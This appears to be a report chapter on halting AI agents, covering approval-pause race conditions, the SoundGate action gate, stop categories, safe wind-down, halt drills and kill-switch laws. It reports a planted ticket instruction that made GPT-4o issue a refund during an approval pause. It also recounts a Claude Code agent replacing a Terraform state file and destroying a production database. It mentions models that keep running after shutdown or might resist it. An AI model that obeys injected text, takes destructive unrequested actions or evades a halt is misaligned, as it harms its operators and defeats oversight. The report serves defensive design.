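The developer also ran LangGraph with live models on three tasks, chosen because they tended to trigger the parallel failure. A risky action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

The workflow in this test put the approval on one branch and the risky action on another, so every run in which the model requested the calls together would leak. The 215 cases therefore measure how often these models request a risky call alongside others on tasks that encourage it.

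This pattern seems much less common in ordinary work. The developer recorded GPT-4o and Claude on an independent customer-service benchmark, in which they made tool calls in 431 turns. Of these, 71 contained a call that would need approval, and none of the 71 combined it with a harmless lookup, as happened in the live test. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 turns containing a call that would need approval, while Claude never did. The developer therefore describes the problem as latent, meaning serious but uncommon in everyday use.

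That is only limited reassurance for a company. On five tasks that each consist of two separate actions, such as releasing software and telling the team, GPT-4o requested both actions at once in all 500 runs. Paying a bill and emailing the receipt is a task of this kind. Attackers can also cause an agent to request several actions at once. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the refund went out during the pause every time.

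The developer also found 13 public bug reports that directly describe failures of these kinds. Six concern repetition on resume, and two concern work that continued after a cancellation. The other five concern parallel approvals, but none of them describes an action that took effect while somebody was still deciding. The reports show that these failures occur outside the tests, but not how often.

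### Would a more robust engine help?

One possible answer is to run the agent on a durable-execution engine, which records the result of every completed step so that a program can recover from a crash without repeating its work. SoundGate's developer ran the same kinds of test on Temporal, a well-known engine of this kind.

Temporal passed the repetition test. An action that finished before an approval pause happened only once, even after the developer shut down the program and forced a complete replay from the log. The other failures still occurred with Temporal: a parallel action took effect while the workflow waited for approval, and an action that overran its deadline took effect after the timeout.

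Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running tool only when the tool reports that it is still running. A tool that sent such reports stopped in time, but one that didn't went on to complete its action. Temporal's documentation states that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation. Still, a company that moves its agent to such an engine hoping for a reliable stop gets only one of the four guarantees from the engine itself.

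### How SoundGate works

A framework has three options when a risky action runs in parallel with an approval. It can make the action wait, which loses the speed of running in parallel. It can let the action through. Or it can send it to a component outside the normal schedule, which holds it until someone decides. SoundGate takes the third option and runs as a separate program.

The company adds a wrapper of about 20 lines of code to its agent's tools. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, the wrapper submits the action to the gate, and the tool proceeds only if the gate answers "release". Each submission names the run, gives the action a key and indicates whether it needs approval. For a supplier payment, a good key would be the invoice number. The gate then goes through its checks in a fixed order:

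```
submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled:                return REFUSE
    if (run, key) was released before:  return REFUSE
    if (run, key) was rejected:         return REFUSE
    if needs_approval:                  hold it, return WAIT
    otherwise: record it as released,   return RELEASE
```

The gate holds an action until someone approves or rejects it. It accepts a decision only with a valid HMAC, the keyed checksum that HUMMBL's switch also uses. An approval releases the action once. A rejection is permanent, so the gate also refuses the same action if it is submitted again. When someone cancels a run, the gate drops every action it was holding for that run and refuses any that arrive later, including requests from worker threads still running after the cancellation.

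The gate uses the key to identify duplicates. If the wrapper generated a new key for each attempt, the gate would treat a repeated payment as a new one. If two different payments shared a key, the gate would refuse the second, which would be inconvenient but at least visible.

The third guarantee is "at most once", which means a payment might not be sent at all. If the runtime crashes after the gate releases a payment but before the tool sends it, the gate treats a retry as a duplicate and the supplier never gets paid. Somebody should therefore compare the gate's list of released payments with the payments that were actually sent.

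In its durable mode, the gate flushes each change to disk before responding. After the developer killed and restarted the gate, it still rejected duplicates and late actions from cancelled runs. If a tool can't reach the gate, the wrapper blocks the action, so the system fails closed.

### The condition: every action must pass through

This holds only for actions that go through the gate, which is again hard to ensure when an agent has a shell. The developer tested operating-system rules that block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate. If someone forgets to wrap a tool, its network calls then fail with an error instead of bypassing the gate.

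Network rules don't stop file deletions, so the developer also tested rules that block all file changes or allow them only in a particular folder. Neither suits an agent that installs updates across the whole server.

The gate also relies on the wrapper to identify the run and specify whether an action needs approval. An agent that could change the wrapper could mark its payments as not needing approval. The developer's guarantees for the gate don't cover wrappers that supply false information, so the wrapper, like the switch itself, has to be out of the agent's reach.

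The gate also cannot take back a release. If someone cancels the run after the gate has released a payment but before the tool has sent it, the payment still goes out. This is a smaller version of the same gap between check and use. SoundGate's fourth guarantee is strict only for actions the gate has not yet released.

### What the developer proved and what the developer tested

The formal verification applies to a model of the gate's decision logic. One proof covers operations that arrive one after another. An exhaustive search checked every possible order of simultaneous operations in small cases, the largest with about 75 million states. Another proof extended the result to any number of runs and actions.

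A proof about a model doesn't guarantee that the actual program behaves the same way, so the developer ran 12 million random operations through both and found no difference in their results. A separate tool tried the possible orderings of two competing threads in the real program. This is strong testing, but not a proof. The work also uncovered two bugs. One could have released a held action twice if a tool resubmitted it and declared that it no longer needed approval.

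The proofs do not cover the wrapper, the network connection, the storage or the version of the gate that runs on several machines. The developer tested some of these, for example by sending about 180,000 malformed messages, none of which led to a release. When the developer repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no risky action escaped. No outside team appears to have tried to break SoundGate.

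The gate adds little delay. On the developer's workstation, a request to it took a median of about 53 microseconds without storage and around 10 milliseconds in durable mode. In 20 customer-service conversations, the gate immediately approved every change and released all 20. It added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per change to conversations that lasted over half a minute. The sample is small, but a delay of this size would hardly matter for payments.

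### One payment, with and without the gate

The maintenance agent is about to pay a supplier 180 USDC for invoice 318, as part of run 52. Its payment tool runs on a separate thread and first spends three seconds downloading the invoice. The administrator notices something wrong and presses the runtime's cancel button. In this example, the signing service does not check the halt record. The cancel button also notifies the gate, if there is one.

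| Time | Event | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The tool starts the download | No money has moved | No money has moved |
| 1 s | The administrator cancels run 52 | The runtime reports a cancellation, but the thread carries on | The same, and the gate records the cancellation |
| 3 s | The tool tries to pay | The service signs, and 180 USDC leaves | The gate refuses, and the tool never contacts the service |
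| 60 s | A colleague who doesn't know about the cancellation starts run 53 | The agent may pay the invoice a second time | The gate releases the payment, because nobody has cancelled run 53 |

At three seconds, the gate does what the cancel button appeared to promise. A ten-second lease alone might not have stopped this payment.

The last row shows why cancelling a run doesn't halt the agent. SoundGate's record covers only run 52, so it doesn't block a new run. To halt the agent, the gate would also have to read the halt record and refuse all of that agent's runs. The duplicate check compares keys only within one run, so if run 52 had paid the invoice before the administrator cancelled the run, run 53 could pay the invoice again.

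The web company can deal with both problems in the signing service, where the payment commits. While it holds the lock, the service would check the current halt epoch, the bookkeeper's approval and its own permanent list of paid invoices, and then sign. This also removes the gap after a release, because no separate tool has to act on the answer.

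## Stopping at once or in an orderly way

A halt that reaches the signing service between two payments does little harm, because the service refuses the next payment and a supplier has to wait. But suppose the maintenance agent has just taken the company's website offline to move its database to a larger disk. If everything stops at that moment, the website stays offline until somebody brings it back. Stopping is always safe for only one class of rules.

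### Rules that stopping can't break

*What Can Be Enforced?* proves the claim for what computer scientists call safety properties. These are rules that an agent can only break at a definite point, and no later action can make up for the violation. For example, the first message sent after the user revokes access permanently breaks the rule "Send nothing after the user revokes access." The preprint treats an agent's behavior as a sequence of actions. A bad prefix is a sequence that has already broken the rule.

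Blocking an action replaces it with one that has no outside effect. The sequence of effects stays the same, so if it contained no bad prefix before, it contains none now. The same reasoning covers a halt, which blocks every later action. The proof requires that at least one way of behaving satisfies the rule (the rule is nonempty) and that the agent has not already broken it.

The proof doesn't consider how an agent reacts to a refusal. The preprint also reports 389 pairs of test runs. One run in each pair had a gate, in which a small language model judged each action, and the other had none. In 29 pairs the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 22 it succeeded only with it. With a stricter gate, the numbers were 34 and 5. Blocking one action can therefore lead an agent to a different harmful one. A full halt avoids this because the agent can't try again.

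### Duties to finish something

The rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because no finite sequence of actions breaks it. The confirmation could always come next. The preprint uses this rule to show what a gate can't enforce. A gate can't make the agent send the confirmation after allowing the payment, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that would have confirmed. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this only works for actions that can wait.

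An agent halted between two linked steps leaves its task unfinished. A database migration may stop with half the records in the old format and half in the new, so that neither version of the website can read them all. A trading program may stop after buying shares it was due to sell a minute later, and the firm loses money if the price falls.

Sometimes the harm from stopping an agent at once is less obvious. Suppose a website runs on two servers, and an agent takes one out of service to patch it. If the agent is halted before it puts that server back, the website still works, but it will go down if the other server fails.

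A deadline doesn't solve the problem. A requirement like "The website must be back within an hour" is violated at a definite moment, but a gate can't prevent the violation because it can only block actions, not the passage of time. Stopping the agent may even guarantee that it misses the deadline.

After a halt, the company therefore needs to bring the affected systems to a safe state, in which people can leave them alone without the harm growing. The wallet is in a safe state if it has no payments or allowances outstanding, but the offline website is not, because the harm grows the longer it stays down.

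### Three ways to stop a machine

Stopping a machine at the wrong moment can also be dangerous. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The machine column below follows the descriptions in *Stop Categories*, part of the documentation from the robot maker Universal Robots.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power immediately | Refuse all the agent's actions, end its processes and disable its credentials, leaving its work as it is |
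| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Give the agent no new work, bring its unfinished work to a safe state, then do the same |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on | Stop the agent at a convenient point, but keep its processes and credentials |

For an agent, category 2 is a pause, not a halt. *Stop Category*, by the industrial sensor maker wenglor, explains that category 2 is for changing operating modes, not for stopping a machine in danger. The web company could use the equivalent during planned maintenance, but not after the agent has tried to send the customer database to a stranger.

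According to *stop and emergency stop function*, by the motor manufacturer Kollmorgen, the builder must choose the stop category by assessing the machine's risks, and a category 0 stop must have priority. For an agent, this means an administrator should be able to cut off an orderly stop if it starts to go wrong.

### Why the agent shouldn't clean up after itself

Robots and AI agents differ in what carries out a controlled stop. A robot's drives can brake the arm because they are usually not what went wrong. In an agent, the component that has the most information about the unfinished work may also be the one that caused the halt. If the company tells the agent to finish safely and then stop, it has to leave the agent's credentials active. An attacker's text may still be in the model's input, and the agent can keep requesting more time.

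An agent can also do serious damage while cleaning up, even when no attacker is involved. Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes a case from February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform tracks the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating everything again.

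Grigorev cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicate resources. He asked the agent to delete only these. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the state file lists. The command deleted a course platform's live database, which held 2.5 years of student work, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's cloud service found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database a day later.

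Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. But the cancelled command had only left some unwanted resources, and the clean-up destroyed the database.

### A separate procedure with few rights

The company should instead halt the agent immediately and have a separate program wind down its work. People should write this program in advance, as a fixed list of steps that doesn't consult a model. The program needs its own account, which the enforcement points continue to accept during the halt. For the disk move, that account might be allowed to stop the copying, choose which of two disks the database uses, and restart the website. It could not access the wallet or lift the halt.

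The program also needs reliable information about what the agent has done. `terraform destroy` is a fixed procedure too, and it worked as designed but used the wrong state file. The maintenance agent therefore must not be able to alter the wind-down program or the log of completed steps that the program uses. The enforcement points can write that log as they allow each step.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar separation for agents that control robots. A layer outside the agent checks its actions, monitors them as they run and takes over recovery when something goes wrong. They trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly checked controller can override a more capable but less trusted one.

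In 1,000 simulated trials, recovery succeeded 90.7% of the time without breaking a policy. When conditions changed while an action was running, unsafe continuation fell from 100% to 22.2%. The remaining failures occurred partly because the layer detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution. These results support separating recovery from the agent, but they come from the framework's developers and don't involve a real robot.

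### Undoing completed steps

Winding down often means undoing work that the agent has already finished. Database researchers worked on this problem decades ago, for jobs that run for hours and would otherwise block everyone else's access to the data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which takes effect separately. The programmer also supplies a compensating transaction for each step, C1 for T1 and so on, except that the last step doesn't need one. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences runs:

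```
T1, T2, ..., Tn
T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1
```

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the j steps it completed, starting with the latest.

Compensation cancels what a step did, but may not return the data to its earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Restoring a whole snapshot after a halt can likewise erase changes that others made after the snapshot was taken.

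A system can also use forward recovery, resuming from a saved point and completing the remaining steps instead of undoing the earlier ones. This suits jobs that can always succeed eventually, such as calculating interest on a bank's accounts, and it needs no compensating transactions, which can be hard to write.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe a separate program, the saga daemon, that finishes the work if the original process dies. After a crash, the operating system restarts the daemon, which looks up the incomplete jobs and runs the necessary steps. Because the daemon needs the code for those steps, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing it in the database before the rest of the job begins. The web company would therefore not let the agent take the website offline until the code for bringing it back is stored.

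A compensating transaction can fail too, for example because it needs a file that no longer exists. The system then can't undo the work and may not be able to continue either. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing an alternative version of the step or calling a programmer to fix it. They concede that manual repair isn't elegant but consider it practical.

Some actions have no real compensation. The company can send a correction after a wrong email, but it can't make the recipient forget the first one. It can ask a supplier to return a payment, but the supplier may refuse. Nobody can take back customer data that a stranger has copied. An agent should therefore leave such steps until last wherever possible, so that if it is halted earlier, everything it has done can still be undone.

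### The kill function in trading

Trading firms already have to separate stopping from cleaning up. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

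ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in *Kill functionality* (2017) that the function can be a combination of switches and procedures rather than a single piece of software, as long as one decision by the firm leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them.

The kill function can cancel unexecuted orders because nobody has accepted them yet, but it doesn't reverse executed trades. Suppose an algorithm has bought 10,000 shares at €20 and placed an order to sell them at €20.05. The kill function stops the algorithm and cancels the sell order, but the firm still owns the shares. If the price drops by €1 before a trader can sell them, the firm loses €10,000.

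Besides arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, the regulation requires a firm to have "alternative arrangements" for managing its outstanding orders and positions. The firm must also be able to shut the algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. It could meet both requirements by cancelling the algorithm's orders at once and having a trader sell the shares gradually.

Trading venues have similar powers under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). They can cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, which is useful if the firm's own switch fails. The same provision lets them cancel executed trades only when the venue's own systems malfunction, so a firm can't rely on it to undo a bad purchase by its algorithm.

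These rules are a useful model for dividing the work, but they don't show how well firms carry it out. In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance for national supervisors because their practices had diverged in areas including testing and governance. The guidance also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

### Choosing a stop during a disk migration

The web company can follow the same division. Its rule might be:

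1. Halt the agent immediately, whatever it is doing.
2. If an unfinished job is already in a safe state, leave it there.
3. Otherwise, run the wind-down program if it should do less harm than waiting for a person.
4. If there is no suitable program, stop the job where it is and call someone.

The third step involves a comparison. Let c be the hourly cost of leaving the job unfinished, w the hours the wind-down takes, and h the hours until a person can take over. If q is the chance that the wind-down goes wrong and D the damage it would then do, the program should run when

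```
c × w + q × D < c × h
```

Suppose the website loses $200 for each hour offline, the administrator is three hours away, and the wind-down takes three minutes. A botched wind-down would damage the database and cost $5,000. If the chance of that is 2%, running the wind-down has an expected cost of $110, compared with $600 for leaving the website offline until the administrator arrives. Waiting is better once the chance exceeds 11.8%. If the agent may have tampered with the log of completed steps, the chance could be 20%, which would raise the expected cost of the wind-down to $1,010.

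The best response also depends on how far the migration has got. The agent takes the website offline, copies the database to the new disk, brings the website back on that disk, and then erases the old one.

| When the halt arrives | Condition of the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is half finished | The old disk is complete | Stop the copying and restart the website from the old disk |
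| The copy is finished, but the website is still offline | Both disks appear complete | Restart from the old disk, because nobody has checked the copy |
| Customers are using the new disk | Only the new disk has their latest orders | Leave the website running and keep the old disk |
| The agent is erasing the old disk | Only the new disk is complete | Stop the erasure at once |

Only the first two cases need the wind-down program. In the third, the website is already in a safe state unless the agent has corrupted the copy, and switching back would lose new orders. In the fourth, no program can undo the erasure, but stopping it might save some of the old data.

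If an agent is converting a disk to a new format in place, there is no second copy of the data, and stopping halfway could make the disk unreadable, so the safest course is to let the conversion finish. But halting the agent normally ends the programs running under its account, so a separate service should run such conversions from the start, at the agent's request. The service would run only a standard conversion program, without network access and with settings that people have approved. The switch could then halt the agent immediately without interrupting the conversion.

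## Testing whether a halt works

A broken kill switch is hard to notice. Customers complain within minutes if the web company's website goes down, but if the switch breaks, the maintenance agent goes on patching the server and paying suppliers as before. The company finds out only when it next tries to stop the agent.

Ordinary changes can break the halt. In March the administrator replaces the agent's cloud token, but the halt record still lists the old one, so a halt would disable a token that nobody uses. In May the agent starts using a sub-agent with its own account on a second server, and nobody adds that account to the record. In June a colleague gives the agent a tool that pays small bills with the company's credit card. These payments don't go through the signing service, so it doesn't check them.

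Few organisations would catch such faults. ITPro reports that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"The switch worked" could mean that the switch accepted the command, that the agent stopped, or that the agent's effects stopped.

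The first claim is easy to check by confirming that the halt record reads "halted, epoch 7" and that every enforcement point has acknowledged it. But a cloud service will acknowledge the halt just as promptly if it has disabled the wrong token.

To show that the agent has stopped, the company needs evidence from outside the agent, such as the enforcement points' logs and the model provider's usage records. Inactivity isn't enough, because an agent with no bills to pay makes no payments even when it is running. The tester has to attempt an action, such as requesting a payment of 1 USDC with the agent's credentials. The same request should succeed before the halt, since otherwise a refusal may only mean that the credential had expired. An agent can keep running for days after a company orders a halt. OpenAI found a saved version of its model still running four days after it had ended all use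 of the model family.

The tester looks for effects in the things the agent acts on, such as the wallet's balance, the card statement, the outgoing mail and the customers' files. The tester has to wait as long as the slowest effect could take to appear. If the scheduler pays suppliers on Fridays, a check on Tuesday evening can't show that payments have stopped. No wait is long enough for an allowance with no expiry date, so the tester has to look for the allowance itself.

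In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill for broadband providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notice to a vendor and a queued account update, and withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions and delegated tasks stopped, whether the credentials still work and what the logs recorded.

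### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a tester sends n forbidden requests to the signing service during a halt, and the service refuses them all. If the service wrongly approves each request with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3/n
```

For 300 refusals, the bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for small numbers, where the exact formula gives a bound of 45% after five successful drills and 22% after twelve. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 refusals in a row.

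The trials have to be independent. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel refused 300 modifications after they engaged its kill switch, but they engaged the switch only once. That is a single trial of whether engaging the switch works, and one success only rules out failure rates above 95%.

The trials also have to resemble the requests the service will face in a real halt, but an attacker can deliberately send different ones. Suppose the service wrongly approves 1% of possible requests, all of them in an outdated message format. A tester who picks requests at random will get about one in a hundred approved, but the 1% bound doesn't apply to an attacker who knows about the format and can get through every time. Even if each attempt independently has only a 1% chance, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would therefore learn more from a few skilled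 people looking for different ways past the halt than from thousands of similar requests.

### How often to test

Suppose faults that disable the switch appear at random at a rate of λ per year, and nobody notices them until the next test. If each test finds any fault and the company repairs it at once, the chance that the switch is broken t years after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). This starts at zero and rises until the next test. If the tests are T years apart, the average chance that the switch fails when someone needs it is

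```
1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)   ≈   λT/2   when λT is small
```

With one fault every two years, λ is 0.5 per year. Monthly tests then give an average failure chance of about 2%, and yearly tests give 21%. (For yearly tests, λT is too large for the shortcut, which would give 25%.) If the company never tests, the chance that the switch is broken after three years is 78%.

The three real faults described earlier all followed a change someone made, so the company should also test the halt after adding any credential, sub-agent or tool.

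The formula also assumes that the test can find every fault. If the drill can't detect a fifth of them, those faults accumulate at 0.1 per year, however often the company runs it. After three years, there is a 26% chance that at least one is present, compared with under 2% for the faults that a monthly drill can detect. Adding a check for the undetected faults would help far more than running the same drill every week.

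### A drill for the maintenance agent

The outdated token and the unlisted account exist only in the company's live system, so a drill on a test copy could miss them. The company should halt the real agent at a quiet hour, using test payments of 1 USDC to an address the company owns. Restoring the backup on the live server would overwrite new data, so the tester can instead restore it to a spare machine with the same credentials and network access.

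| Step | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Triggers the switch while the agent is running a shell job and a sub-agent | Within ten seconds, both have stopped, and every domain refuses a harmless test action made with the agent's credentials |
| Restart | Reboots the server and waits until a scheduled job is overdue | The runtime shows "halted" and loads nothing else, the job doesn't run, and every domain still refuses the test actions |
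| Old backup | Restores a snapshot from before the halt | The restored record reads "clear", but the agent stays halted because the epochs differ |
| Network | After a reset, disconnects the signing service from the switch, waits for payments to stop, triggers a new halt and reconnects | Payments stop within ten seconds of the disconnection and don't resume after the reconnection |
| Payment | After another reset, starts a payment and triggers the switch before it is complete | The service signs the payment before it confirms the halt, or not at all, and after the next reset the agent doesn't pay the same invoice again |

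The wallet's lease lasts ten seconds, and the first pass condition assumes the company has put the cloud account on the same lease. The network step needs a running agent, because a halted one would make no payments even if the service failed open. This step first tests whether the service fails closed, then whether the halt is latched. The resets also show whether the people who can lift a halt still have their signing keys.

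The payment step is the hardest to test. If the gap between the service's check and its signature lasts a tenth of a second in a three-second payment, a halt triggered at a random moment has a 1 in 30 chance of landing in the gap. The tester would need about 90 tries for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. An easier method is to add a delay of several seconds between the check and the signature in a test copy of the service, and trigger the halt during the delay.

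### When a second stopping path helps

The company may want a second way to stop the agent in case the switch fails. Two ways to stop it are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. If two independent ways each fail 2% of the time, both fail together 0.04% of the time.

A weakness shared by both paths reduces this benefit. If it causes one in ten of each path's failures, both paths fail together about 0.23% of the time, nearly six times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The shared weakness could be a network, a cloud account or the administrator's phone. It could also be the list of the agent's credentials, because a sub-agent missing from that list would escape both paths. To find such weaknesses, the company can check whether losing any single component would disable both paths. It can then switch off the first path in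 a drill and try to stop the agent with the second.

The second path also has to stop the same actions as the first. Asking the model's provider to block the agent can't substitute for the signing service, because it would not prevent a scheduled payment that doesn't use a model.

Cutting the electricity doesn't rely on software, but it can still fail to halt an AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly and lawfully cut power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. They might not know where the system was running. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The web company's equivalent is to have its hosting provider switch off the server, which it should count as a second path only after trying it.

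### What a proof leaves uncovered

A drill tries a few sequences of events, but a formal proof can cover every possible sequence. For example, a proof might show that the signing service never signs a payment after confirming a halt, whatever order the requests and the halt arrive in. That would be much better evidence about the tenth-of-a-second gap than 90 attempts to hit it.

As with SoundGate, the proof would cover only a mathematical description of the service, not the running program or its network connection. It would also depend on assumptions, such as the agent having no copy of the wallet key, which somebody has to check on the actual machines. The proof may no longer apply after an update to the program.

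The company's proof about the signing service also wouldn't show that a halted agent can't pay some other way. The proof would still hold after a colleague added the credit-card tool in June, even though a halted agent could still pay by card. The drill would catch this only if the tester knew about the tool. But if the tester compared the company's bank and card statements with the list of payments the service had signed, the card payments would show up even if nobody had thought to look for them.

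### What the law asks

None of the main laws and proposals on stopping AI would clearly apply to the maintenance agent, because they concern large developers, advanced models or high-risk uses. They include Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, two other federal bills that would require an emergency button, and plans in California. They ask for very little persistence or reach:

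| Law or proposal | Status | Must a halt survive restarts? | Must it reach other domains? | Must anyone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with its application postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No | No | No specific test of the stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No | No | Not in advance, but an audit follows an emergency order |
| AI Emergency Button Acts | Introduced in the Senate and the House | None reported | None reported | None reported |
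| California's September order | In force, but only orders a review | No | No | The review considers continuous independent checks |
| California's November recommendations | Not law | None reported | Partly, since tests would cover copies of the model | Yes, with an independent evaluator |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to let the people overseeing a system halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 9 adds a general requirement to test high-risk systems. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

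The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The draft of 13 July would require the operator to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, such as a loss of control, the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown. The operator would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would then verify this through an audit, an on-site inspection or other forensic review.

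But the draft requires no test before an emergency. It also excuses a technical defect if the operator corrects it within 30 days of discovery, so if an operator never tests its switch, the 30 days might not begin for years. A shutdown would cut off the model but not the credentials and scheduled jobs that an agent uses on a customer's server. The operator would have to notify users where practicable, which would at least give the web company a reason to halt its agent in other domains.

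Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, its sponsor, wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US and let the developers decide when to use it. On 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed up the bill, as Anews reports in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could extend to software that doctors use to analyse prescriptions. Eight days later, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name. Another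 bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop standards for controlling agents, according to ITPro.

Colgan and colleagues argued in October that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to stop it. California's plans address the method more directly. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). His executive order of 18 September 2026 asks experts whether it would be feasible and effective to require a kill switch by law, with an independent body continually verifying that it works, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order does not itself require a switch.

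The resulting recommendations go further. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists verified shutdown plans for companies and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Wiblin, who supports the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to test how a shutdown could fail. The model might resist or copy itself elsewhere, or outsiders might gain access to the shutdown controls. This testing requirement is an advance on the federal bills because it would make companies look for failures before an emergency.

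According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations would have officials lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The order wouldn't expire on its own, but officials could lift it before anyone knew what had gone wrong. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin notes that a law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028.

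California would also need enough qualified evaluators, and Wiblin doubts that there are enough yet. Evaluators may also hesitate to report a failed shutdown test if the company being tested is paying them. A METR employee told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluators instead of letting companies hire their own.
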